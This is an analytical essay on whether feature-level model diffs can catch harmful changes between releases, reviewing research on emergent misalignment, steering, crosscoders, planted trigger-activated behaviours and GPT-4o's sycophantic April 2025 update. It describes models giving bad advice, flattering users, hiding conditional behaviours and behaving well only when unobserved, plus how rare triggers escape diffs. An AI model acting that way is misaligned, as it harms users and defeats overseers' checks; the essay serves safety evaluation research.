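Steering experiments are limited as evidence about updates because researchers often change activations much more than an update might. Wang and colleagues express steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation. Their weakest setting, 0.05, equals the movement of 5 in 100 from the worked example. The first screening used 0.4, which is 16% of the squared length, and the strongest setting was 0.75, or 56%. These experiments show that a single direction is enough to change a broad behaviour, but not that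 a small movement along it is enough.

### Updates confined to one direction

Researchers have also trained models in a way that restricts the update itself to one direction. They freeze the model's weights and train a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter. In the smallest kind, with rank 1, the adapter consists of two vectors $a$ and $b$ and a fixed scale $s$. A weight matrix $W$ that used to turn its input $x$ into $Wx$ now produces

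$$Wx + s\,(a \cdot x)\, b$$

Whatever the input, the adapter can only move this matrix's output along $b$. The vector $a$ determines how far, so the movement may be large on some inputs and absent on others. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the adapter has 10,000 trained numbers, compared with 25 million in the matrix. An ideal diff of the matrix's output before and after training would have one entry.

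Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix is enough to cause emergent misalignment, according to a summary by Wang and colleagues. Turner's team also found misalignment in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the team's datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice caused emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

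Another group has since repeated the rank-1 result in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026). They trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, and the misalignment rate rose sharply. Since they are critical of other claims about emergent misalignment, their replication is good evidence that the basic effect is real.

One direction can control a large behaviour, so a small number of changed features does not show that behaviour has stayed the same. However, a rank-1 adapter does not limit how far activations move along that direction, and Rao and colleagues gave theirs a large scaling factor. Later layers may also turn the one changed direction into many changed features, so a diff taken there could list more of them.

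Soligo and colleagues, also in 2025, looked for a direction that misaligned models have in common. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding the resulting vector to the original model made it misaligned. Removing the vector from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. Directions from models trained on different bad advice were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

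### The disputes of 2026

These results suggest that all such models may share one misalignment direction. Several papers from 2026 dispute this, or dispute how robust the phenomenon is. The second premise does not require a shared direction. If an update can broadly change one model's behaviour by changing one feature, then changing only a few features does not guarantee a small effect, even if another update would change a different feature.

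The evidence for a universal direction is limited because it comes only from low-rank fine-tunes of one released checkpoint, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out. The researchers also inferred, rather than measured, that the direction already mattered for alignment in the original chat model.

Li, Dai and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the direction varies with the training data even when the starting model is the same. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, with an average similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, just rewriting the same medical advice as code changed the direction, which then had a similarity of 0.46 with the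 original.

They also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own misalignment direction | 1.30% |
| The direction from the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

This is strong evidence against a universal direction, but it also counts against the premise, because removing a single direction had a large effect. Removing the model's own direction eliminated about 71% of its misalignment, and removing the other direction more than tripled it. The first result also avoids the problem with strong steering, because the researchers removed something already present in the model's activations instead of adding something to them.

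Li and colleagues also reject the idea that these models acquire a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question's activation was from the average for the training questions. The further away a question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also ties the effect to the training data, although there the type of task matters more than the subject. These findings affect how to explain the behaviour and predict where it will appear, but not whether a single changed direction can produce it.

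Evidence on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, bears more directly on the premise. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they picked the five heads that did most to move the original model's activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three of the five heads were the same in all copies. They then had each copy generate answers with the outputs of its five heads replaced by what the same heads in the original model would have produced.

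| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The five heads are fewer than 1% of the model's 576. Although the rest of the fine-tuned model stayed the same, most of the financial and sports misalignment disappeared. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, and the result for medical advice is much weaker. A head can also carry many features. Even so, the experiment shows that a small part of a real update can account for most of the change in behaviour.

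Rao and colleagues trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model resisted the second round of bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid improvement largely disappeared and the model became misaligned again. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust the phenomenon is, but they don't claim it is absent. Their result mainly affects claims about how easily developers can reverse the change.

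An overall misalignment score can also hide differences in behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models, after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that the toxic persona latent led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal actions but not to make more factual errors, whereas a latent for satire did increase errors. One direction can therefore control a large behaviour without controlling everything that a misalignment score covers.

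These disputes don't weaken the case against counting features, but they do weaken the idea that developers could monitor one direction in every model. The studies of fine-tuned models mostly concern how many directions or heads are responsible, not how far the activations moved, so the sensitivity argument is still the main support for the claim that a small movement can be dangerous.

### Finding and reversing a concentrated change

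A defender of short diffs can reply that a change concentrated in one direction is the easiest kind to deal with, because reviewers have little to inspect and, if the feature looks dangerous, can suppress it or retrain the model. A change spread over thousands of features would be much harder to understand.

Good evidence supports the first part of this reply. Wang and colleagues found that comparing the original model with a single misaligned model was enough to identify the most relevant latents. The texts that most activated latent #10 gave a clear idea of what it represented. Its activity also rose before the misalignment score did, so it could have served as an early warning. With the Delta-Crosscoder, examining three latents per model was likewise enough to find all ten planted behaviours.

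However, Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had questions that reliably brought it out. They used those questions to rank the latents and to measure the effect of steering. When they ranked the latents on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten important latents were outside the top 1,000. Reviewers who did not know what they were looking for would have had to read dozens of descriptions to reach the toxic persona. Steering would not have helped them either unless they tried it on questions where the behaviour could appear, and such questions are difficult to find when the behaviour occurs only on rare inputs.

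Reviewers can't rely on watching for directions they know from earlier models. In the Olmo experiment, the direction from the insecure-code model was almost unrelated to the one from the medical model. Rao and colleagues also tracked how the adapter's vectors turned during training, a signal that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They found sudden turns, but these did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

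Misalignment can be reversed, but less dependably than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on correct examples. After 35 small training steps, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and 0.5% when they were good health advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* also reports that such corrections carry over broadly to other tasks. Given the results of Rao and colleagues, however, researchers have to rule out that a quick reversal depends on something superficial, such as the length of the answers.

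A model may also score low on misalignment when the reversal is incomplete. After the training on health advice, GPT-4o was still more likely to write insecure code than after training on secure code, and the persona latent was still more active than it had been originally. Removing a direction also has risks, as the rise from 4.48% to 15.28% in the Olmo model shows. Developers therefore need to test the corrected model as well.

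A short list of changed latents is worth inspecting because reviewers can study three latents closely, including how the model behaves when they steer with each one, but can't do the same for 3,000. The reassurance comes from what they find, not from how few latents changed. A developer should be more worried by one strengthened latent for toxic characters than by 300 changed latents that reviewers have tested and found harmless.

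## Comparisons made on ordinary, harmless text

Wang and colleagues found GPT-4o's toxic persona because they already had questions that brought out the misbehaviour. Reviewers of a new release usually don't know what to ask, so they compare the two versions on ordinary text. The third premise, coverage, is that this text represents the inputs the new version will receive in use.

### What the samples contain

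Most comparisons use web pages and public chat logs. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations, half from each source. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens from FineWeb (a public collection of web pages), the LMSYS chat logs, the fine-tuning data, and answers that the compared models had written. They cut off every text at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words.

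Counting tokens makes a sample sound larger than it is. If every text were the maximum length, 200 million tokens would come from about 195,000 texts. A service with ten million requests a day receives that many requests in about half an hour.

Samples like these leave out much of what current models do. A model working as an agent, for example to edit a codebase, calls tools and reads the results over a session that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A 1,024-token text can contain at most the opening of such a session, so it can't reveal a change that appears only after many steps. Rare languages also barely appear. A language that makes up 0.01% of the sample would account for about 20 of the 195,000 texts.

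Barez and colleagues warn that red-teaming and other behavioural methods are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under testing while pursuing other goals. This is one reason to look inside a model. But if the relevant feature is active only when the model finds signs that nobody is checking, a comparison on old web pages and chat logs will probably miss it too.

Ordinary text covers more than this list suggests. A feature can be active when a model reads about something, not only when it does it, and people have written a lot online about crime, deceit and weapons. Ordinary text was enough to show what GPT-4o's toxic persona latent represented, and Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders learned their political features from web pages and chats. Such text can reveal that a feature exists, but it can't show that the new version now activates that feature on a kind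 of request missing from the sample.

### Behaviour that never occurs in the sample

Suppose an update adds a dangerous behaviour that one prompt in 10 million triggers. If researchers draw $n$ prompts at random and each has a probability $p$ of triggering the behaviour, the chance that none of them does is

$$(1 - p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If a behaviour occurs on one in ten million prompts, the chance that it never appears in a comparison on a million prompts is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. Yet over a billion prompts in real use, it would occur about 100 times.

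Researchers can also work backwards from an empty sample to the highest rate that is still plausible. At 95% confidence, that is the rate at which a sample of this size would be empty 5% of the time:

$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding zero cases in a million prompts is still consistent with a rate of up to 3 per million, or about 3,000 cases per billion. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three.

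| Prompts in the sample | Chance of missing a one-in-10-million trigger | Cases per billion still possible after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 195,000 | 98% | 15,000 |
| 1 million | 90% | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 37% | 300 |
| 30 million | 5% | 100 |
| 3 billion | practically zero | 1 |

To support a claim that less than one case is expected, the sample has to contain about three times as many prompts as the use it is meant to cover. For a widely used model, that means testing billions of prompts before release.

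Even these limits are optimistic. The rule assumes that the sample is drawn at random from future use, but web pages are not prompts. It also assumes that the draws are independent, but one person's requests resemble each other. If a million prompts came from 20,000 people, and the trigger depended mainly on who was asking, the effective sample size would be closer to 20,000 than a million.

The researchers must also notice the behaviour when it occurs. If the comparison picks up only 40% of cases, the limit for a million prompts rises from 3,000 to 7,500 per billion. The rule doesn't cover attackers, who can send a trigger as often as they like once they discover it, however rare it was among ordinary users.

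### Behaviour too rare to earn a latent

Even if the sample contains a trigger, the diff may have no entry for it, because training assigns latents to whatever reduces the total error most.

Suppose a sample has 100 million tokens. The trigger affects 100 of them, and on each it moves the new version's activation by a vector of length 10. A latent that captured this change would reduce the total squared error by 100 × 10² = 10,000. Suppose the update also changed the model's style slightly, which moves the activation by 0.5 on one token in 100. A latent for the style change would reduce the error by 1,000,000 × 0.5² = 250,000. If the dictionary has room for only one of these latents, training will keep the one for style. The dangerous change would have to affect 2,500 tokens for its latent to reduce the error by as much.

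A larger sample of the same kind of text would not solve this. With a billion tokens, both totals grow tenfold, so the style latent still removes 25 times as much error. Collecting more data can help when the trigger is missing from the sample, but when it is present and rare, researchers have to increase its share of the data.

Training can also discard a rare latent that the crosscoder has already learned. Kassem and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has been inactive for the last 10 million training tokens. Crosscoder training often includes a term that pushes dead latents towards reconstructing something else. If the text that activates a latent appears once in 20 million tokens on average, about 61% of 10-million-token windows will contain none of it.

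### Looking for planted conditional behaviours

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used their stage-wise method to look for changes of this kind in models whose hidden behaviour they already knew. The models had been trained to behave normally unless a particular cue appeared in the prompt. With the cue, one model produced hostile text and another wrote insecure code.

The researchers put examples of the planted behaviour into the data for fine-tuning the dictionary, rather than relying on ordinary text. These examples made up 1% of the mixture, which would be a 100,000-fold increase for a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million prompts.

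In the model with the hostile behaviour, 169 of about 256,000 latents turned sharply in the second step of both routes. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering the model with one of these latents made it hostile without the cue. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the cue was present, but switching off a larger group did.

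The researchers could distinguish the relevant latents from unrelated ones only when they both switched the model and added the examples. A release comparison on ordinary text only switches the model.

Adding such examples can also produce false positives. As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned sharply, more than for the model that had learned it. These latents mostly responded to single words in the added examples, and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. A latent may therefore look suspicious only because of the text researchers chose, so they need to check it by steering.

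In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with the planted coding behaviour, Claude flagged only 8% of the latents that turned sharply, against 4% at random, partly because it was given only short fragments of text. It missed the latent that had turned most, which the researchers judged relevant, because the fragments did not include the cue. *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports that a version of the technique also works on a tiny 33-million-parameter language model.

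Bricken and colleagues list their reliance on the fine-tuning data as a limitation. A developer has the training data for its own update and could include it in the comparison. But the researchers knew which examples contained the planted behaviour, so they could set its share at 1%. A developer who doesn't know which examples are harmful can't raise their share, and those examples may be a tiny part of a large training set.

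*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) extended the stage-wise method to language models that have learned to process images. In PaliGemma 2, about 83,000 of roughly 416,000 latents had turned substantially and were active on general questions about images. To find latents tied to unsafe answers, the researchers ran unsafe prompts and looked for latents that were active much more often than on the general questions, which gave them 1,061 candidates. Removing features found in this way reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 24%. The general questions alone had produced a long list of changes without showing which of them affected safety.

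### Traces of training on unrelated text

All this suggests that a comparison has to include inputs on which the new behaviour appears, but there is some good evidence against that. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) could often tell what a model had been fine-tuned on from activation differences on text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

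Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, does not use a dictionary. The researchers took 10,000 random texts of the kind used to pretrain models and ran the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of each. At the middle layer they subtracted the original activation from the new one, then averaged the differences separately for each of the five positions. This gave them five vectors, which they interpreted in two ways:

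- They inserted each vector into the model while it processed a prompt that asked it to repeat a word, and recorded which words it predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments".
- They steered the fine-tuned model with each vector while it answered unrelated requests. A model trained to love cats brought a cat into a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

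The test covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They were the same four types Kassem and colleagues used: 20 with false facts, six with emergent misalignment, six with the word-hinting game and one with the preference for cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 predicted words were relevant to the training, depending on the type of organism and the model.

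To avoid relying on their own judgement, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents got ordinary answers to the same requests instead. Some agents could also send further prompts to both models. A separate language model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and 4 or more required specific details.

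| What the agent received | Further prompts allowed | Organisms with a grade of 2 or more | Organisms with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences were much more informative than 50 prompts. This is strong evidence that a comparison on harmless text can reveal a change that conversation with the model would miss. It is weaker evidence that reviewers would recognise danger, because an agent could get a grade of 2 on a misaligned model by naming medicine as the subject, without noticing that the advice was bad. With no further prompts, the agent reliably detected bad training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

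Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time, even in texts about something else. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace's direction with the original model's value. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried. In two of them, it also improved predictions on ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace was useful only for the training examples.

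This explanation also suggests where the method will fail. Averaging over many texts brings out a shift present in all of them but hides one present in only a few. Suppose the two activations differ on each text by a constant vector of length 0.5 plus a random vector of length 10. Averaged over 10,000 texts, the random part shrinks to about 10/√10,000 = 0.1, so the constant part stands out. But a shift of length 10 that appears on only one of the 10,000 texts contributes 10/10,000 = 0.001 to the average, far below the noise. The method is therefore good at finding training that affects every input slightly, but it could miss a conditional behaviour if the training had no such general effect.

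### Whether a release resembles narrow fine-tuning

All the fine-tuning data for these organisms concerned one subject or task. Minder, Slocum and colleagues also tested more varied training data. They mixed as many as 80,000 ordinary web texts into the training data of organisms trained on 40,000 documents containing false facts. One web text for every ten documents was enough to weaken the traces substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as many web texts as documents, the steered answers resembled the documents about as little as they would have without the fine-tuning trace.

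In Qwen and Gemma models, the added web text removed most of the traces on unrelated text but only moderately reduced the uptake of the false facts. A model can therefore learn what the documents teach while showing little evidence of it on unrelated text. Uptake fell much more in Llama 3.2 1B, so the weaker trace there may partly reflect weaker learning.

Training for a typical release is closer to the mixed kind than to the narrow kind, because developers combine data on many subjects and train for several purposes at once. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues examined broad chat training, they found minimal or no traces. Training for a particular field, which is narrower than chat training but more varied than a set of documents about cake, left traces that were weaker than those of the narrowest training but still partly detectable. They conclude that the traces seem specific to narrow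 fine-tuning, and warn other researchers that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary updates.

The same concern applies to the evidence for better crosscoders, because the ten organisms on which Kassem and colleagues tested their method were all narrowly trained. If narrow training makes changes unusually easy to find, a developer can learn little about a broad update from success on those ten.

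Narrow fine-tuning is a better comparison for a release whose training ends with a narrow stage, such as a late correction of one behaviour. Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared model organisms with base models that had no chat training, so the difference included both the broad chat training and the later narrow fine-tuning. The agent did about as well as before. Late narrow training can therefore leave a readable trace even on top of a much larger change.

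A developer can use the method to check for such a stage, and should a clear trace of something unexpected appear, it would be a good reason to investigate. But after broad training, the absence of a trace is weak evidence that the training did no harm, because broad training leaves little trace either way. Harmful examples can also change a model's behaviour when they are a minority of the training set. GPT-4o became misaligned when a quarter of its fine-tuning examples were bad health advice, although that experiment mixed the bad advice with good advice rather than with web text, so the proportions are not directly comparable.

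### Answers written by both versions

When researchers run two models on web pages, both models process text that somebody else wrote, so the comparison includes none of the new version's own writing, even if its behaviour has changed. Kassem and colleagues filled this gap by having each version write 100,000 answers.

If the fine-tuned model tends to give reckless advice, its answers will contain reckless advice, and the crosscoder can learn how the two models differ in processing it, even if the researchers don't know in advance that recklessness is the problem. The answers account for about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens, so a behaviour that is common in them will be common enough that the crosscoder may use a latent to represent it.

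The new version's answers to general prompts can reveal only behaviour that those prompts bring out. If 1% of the answers show the behaviour, 100,000 answers will contain about 1,000 examples. If one prompt in 10 million triggers it, the chance of getting even one example in 100,000 answers is about 1%. The answers make a change much easier to find if it appears without a specific trigger, but researchers would still need better-chosen prompts to find one that appears only under rare conditions.

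Kassem and colleagues left out the fine-tuning data in two settings, emergent misalignment and the false claim about the Kansas vote. This test matters to outside auditors, who usually don't have a developer's training data. The crosscoder again found latents for refusal, harmful behaviour and risky financial advice, and steering the original model with the Kansas latent made it accept or reject the false claim, depending on the direction of steering. The comparison still included both models' answers, so the result doesn't show that web pages and chat logs alone would have been enough.

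The evidence is mostly qualitative, and in one respect the result looks worse than with the fine-tuning data. Subtracting the Kansas latent from the fine-tuned model suppressed the false claim when the researchers used that data, but without that data the model still made the claim. The researchers nevertheless describe the effects as preserved.

The difference was also small. Kassem and colleagues report that the most extreme relative decoder norm in the test without fine-tuning data was 52.5, presumably a percentage, which would be 0.525 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. They call this comparable to the results with the data. When they compared two identical copies of a Llama model, the values ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, so 0.525 is outside the range of the noise. But it is well below 0.8 and 0.95, the cut-offs that other researchers use for exclusive latents. By either standard, no latent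 would have counted as exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

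## What comparisons of actual successive releases show

Researchers built most of the models described so far to have a known change. A real release changes many things at once, and nobody has a full list of those changes to check findings against. The best evidence on real updates comes from openly available models whose older versions anyone can still run. For commercial models, outsiders have only the developers' accounts and whatever they can learn by asking the model questions.

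### Correct answers that an update loses

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, asked whether anything measurable while the models run predicts which questions an old version answers correctly and its successor gets wrong. Their study covers lost task performance and general drift in activations and predictions. It does not test safety, and it uses no dictionary of features, so it does not produce a list of changed features.

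They focused on five updates between models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The last column shows the share of questions the old version answered correctly that the new version got wrong on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions.

| Update | Numbers per activation | Average gain in accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 4,096 in both | 6 points | 29.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3 | 4,096 in both | 7 points | 28.3% |
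| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 3,584 in both | 9 points | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 3,584, then 4,096 | 4 points | 29.3% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 3,072, then 3,584 | 20 points | 24.7% |

Llama 3.1's accuracy on the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions was only 0.6 percentage points below Llama 3's, but it missed 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. It must therefore have correctly answered about 259 questions that Llama 3 had missed. In total, more than one question in six changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

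Some of this is probably guesswork. The models had to answer without reasoning, and Llama 3 was right less than a third of the time. When a model gives two options nearly equal probability, a tiny change can switch its answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the models could solve step by step, four of the five updates lost less than 9% of the previously correct answers. But Mistral's update lost 24% on GSM8K and 55% on MATH, a harder set, even though its accuracy on MATH rose by 1.8 points.

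### Whether internal drift predicts the losses

Some of the signals Sheng and Lu tested use only one version of a model. One is confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its chosen option or, for a longer answer, the average log-probability of its tokens. On multiple-choice questions, they also used the gap between the two highest-scoring options and a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over the text.

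Other signals compare the versions. For multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu calculated how far the probabilities of the options had moved. For longer answers, they had both versions score the same text. If $y$ is the answer that the new version wrote, and $\text{NLL}$ is the average negative log-probability per token, the likelihood drift is

$$\Delta_{\text{lik}} = \text{NLL}_{\text{old}}(y) - \text{NLL}_{\text{new}}(y)$$

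It is high when the old version finds the new version's answer much less likely than the new version does. They also averaged the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions over the answer, using the 50 likeliest tokens at each step. The only signal that compares activations is representation drift, the cosine distance between the two versions' last-layer activations on the same text:

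$$\text{drift} = 1 - \cos(h^{\text{old}}, h^{\text{new}})$$

Sheng and Lu tested each signal on the questions that the old version had answered correctly. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen question that the new version got wrong above a randomly chosen one that it still got right. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because a signal can score well just by duplicating information in the new version's confidence, they also fitted one prediction model to confidence alone and another to confidence plus the signal, and compared the two models' scores on questions left out of the fitting.

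On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85. This is how much representation drift at a single token added to confidence, for the three updates where they could compute it:

| Test | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Qwen2 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +0.009 | +0.041 | −0.046 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | −0.008 | +0.004 | −0.020 |
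| GSM8K (maths) | −0.009 | −0.002 | +0.009 |
| MATH (maths) | +0.025 | −0.006 | +0.013 |
| HumanEval (code) | −0.063 | −0.138 | −0.010 |
| MBPP (code) | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.041 |

Drift slightly improved the prediction in six of the 18 cases. It helped much more in one variant, where Sheng and Lu averaged the activations over the whole answer. There, drift raised the prediction score on MATH from 0.57 to about 0.70 for the change from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. So drift can provide information that confidence does not, but a developer could not have known in advance where it would help.

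The signals based on likelihood and KL divergence did somewhat better. They improved predictions on MATH by 0.055 to 0.086 for three of the five updates and helped more often than the other signals on code. The HumanEval results are uncertain because each update lost only 10 to 17 correct answers there. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

On MMLU-Pro, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence scored 0.94 to 1.00 at identifying questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version got wrong. This test covered only questions that the old version had answered correctly, so any different answer was wrong, and detecting change was almost the same as detecting errors. When Sheng and Lu included the questions that the old version had got wrong, the score fell to between 0.67 and 0.77, because many changed answers were then corrections, and the amount of change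 does not show whether an answer got better or worse.

These results are weak evidence against the premise that small internal changes mean small effects. In real updates, the distance an activation moved was a poor predictor of whether the answer got worse. But the results compare questions within each update, so they don't show whether updates with less overall drift make fewer answers worse, and three updates would be too few to settle that. Cosine distance also reduces thousands of numbers to one, and a list of changed features might better predict which answers get worse.

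Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of questions with the highest predicted risk back to the old version. In the best of three cases, Gemma on HumanEval, this recovered 29% of the lost answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two cases showed no clear gain. Sheng and Lu had also chosen the signals after seeing the results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

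OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Free users had an earlier version back by the next day, and paying users were due to get it within hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so users had a great many conversations even in three days.

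According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI forum, OpenAI attributed the flattery to the rewards used in training. The company said it had combined several changes that together weakened the model's main reward signal, and that one of them, a new signal based on user feedback, had probably amplified the flattery. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI concluded it had given these immediate reactions too much weight.

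OpenAI had tested the update, and the results looked good in both offline evaluations and a limited trial with real users. Some expert testers had remarked that the model "felt slightly off", but OpenAI did not give their impressions enough weight. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to add an early testing phase. This kind of release was not unusual, as Willison (2025) noted that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had already had five major updates since its launch.

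Anthropic suggested that a feature-level diff could have flagged the new sycophancy in time, but did not report testing this. Outsiders can't test it because they don't have either version's weights.

A diff might have worked, since the change was broad and showed up in ordinary conversation, which a comparison on chat logs would have covered. But GPT-4o could presumably flatter people before the update, and the new training may only have made it do so more readily. A 2026 study by Galichin and colleagues, cited in Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses its existing features instead of creating new ones. If the update worked this way, a list of new features could have been short or empty. As described earlier, no single latent in Llama came close to matching the sycophantic direction.

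Human testers had noticed something and the company released the update anyway, so detection was only part of the problem. A diff with a clearly labelled flattery latent near the top might have made the testers' doubts more persuasive, but a short list of changed features would have been one more favourable result to weigh against those doubts.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders recorded four negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four positive ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and rated each instance from 1 to 3.

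In October 2025 they tested gpt-5-chat-latest, the name under which OpenAI offers developers the GPT-5 model used in ChatGPT. They took their prompts from the benchmark SpiralBench and compared their results with SpiralBench's mid-August results for the same model name. In August the negative behaviours outweighed the positive ones roughly ten to one. By October the positive behaviours outweighed the negative ones by a margin of the same order of magnitude.

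GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. Human graders, who saw only the October ones, found a smaller gap, rating positive behaviours at an average intensity of 5.05 per turn and negative ones at 1.95. Fourteen conversations is also a small sample. But GPT-4o showed about the same balance in both months, which makes it less likely that a change in the test caused the reversal.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the name points to whatever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so changing the model behind it breaks no promise. The change in this case was an improvement, but a user relying on safety results from August would have had results for a model that behaved very differently. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that attention to benchmarking is "practically for naught" when the deployed model can change overnight. That goes too far, given their own stable result for GPT-4o, but test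 results do need a date when the model behind a name can change.

They also found large differences between ChatGPT's interface and the version offered to developers. For GPT-4o, the average intensity of negative behaviours was 12.70 per turn in the developers' version and 7.40 in ChatGPT, where the model also referred users to outside help about 40 times as often. OpenAI presents the two as the same or nearly the same model. The difference could come from system prompts (standing instructions the company places before the conversation), safety filters, access to tools or further training. A feature-level diff that runs plain text through two sets of weights would miss any change in the prompts and filters around them.

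Behaviour can change without any new training. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on three faults in August 2025, which included misrouting up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and stray characters in its output. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, who wrote the paper, also tried 25 coding prompts by hand on seven Claude models. One database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next, while Sonnet 4.5's output stayed stable. They suspect a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because they also saw the same prompt pass in one run and fail in another.

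### An instrument with a stated resolution

Nobody can tell whether such a difference is real without knowing how much a model's answers vary from run to run. Kaplan built a test of disposition drift, meaning change in a model's stable tendencies, with an estimate of the test's precision. Thirty questions test whether the model declines resources and influence it doesn't need, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions has six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies the answers.

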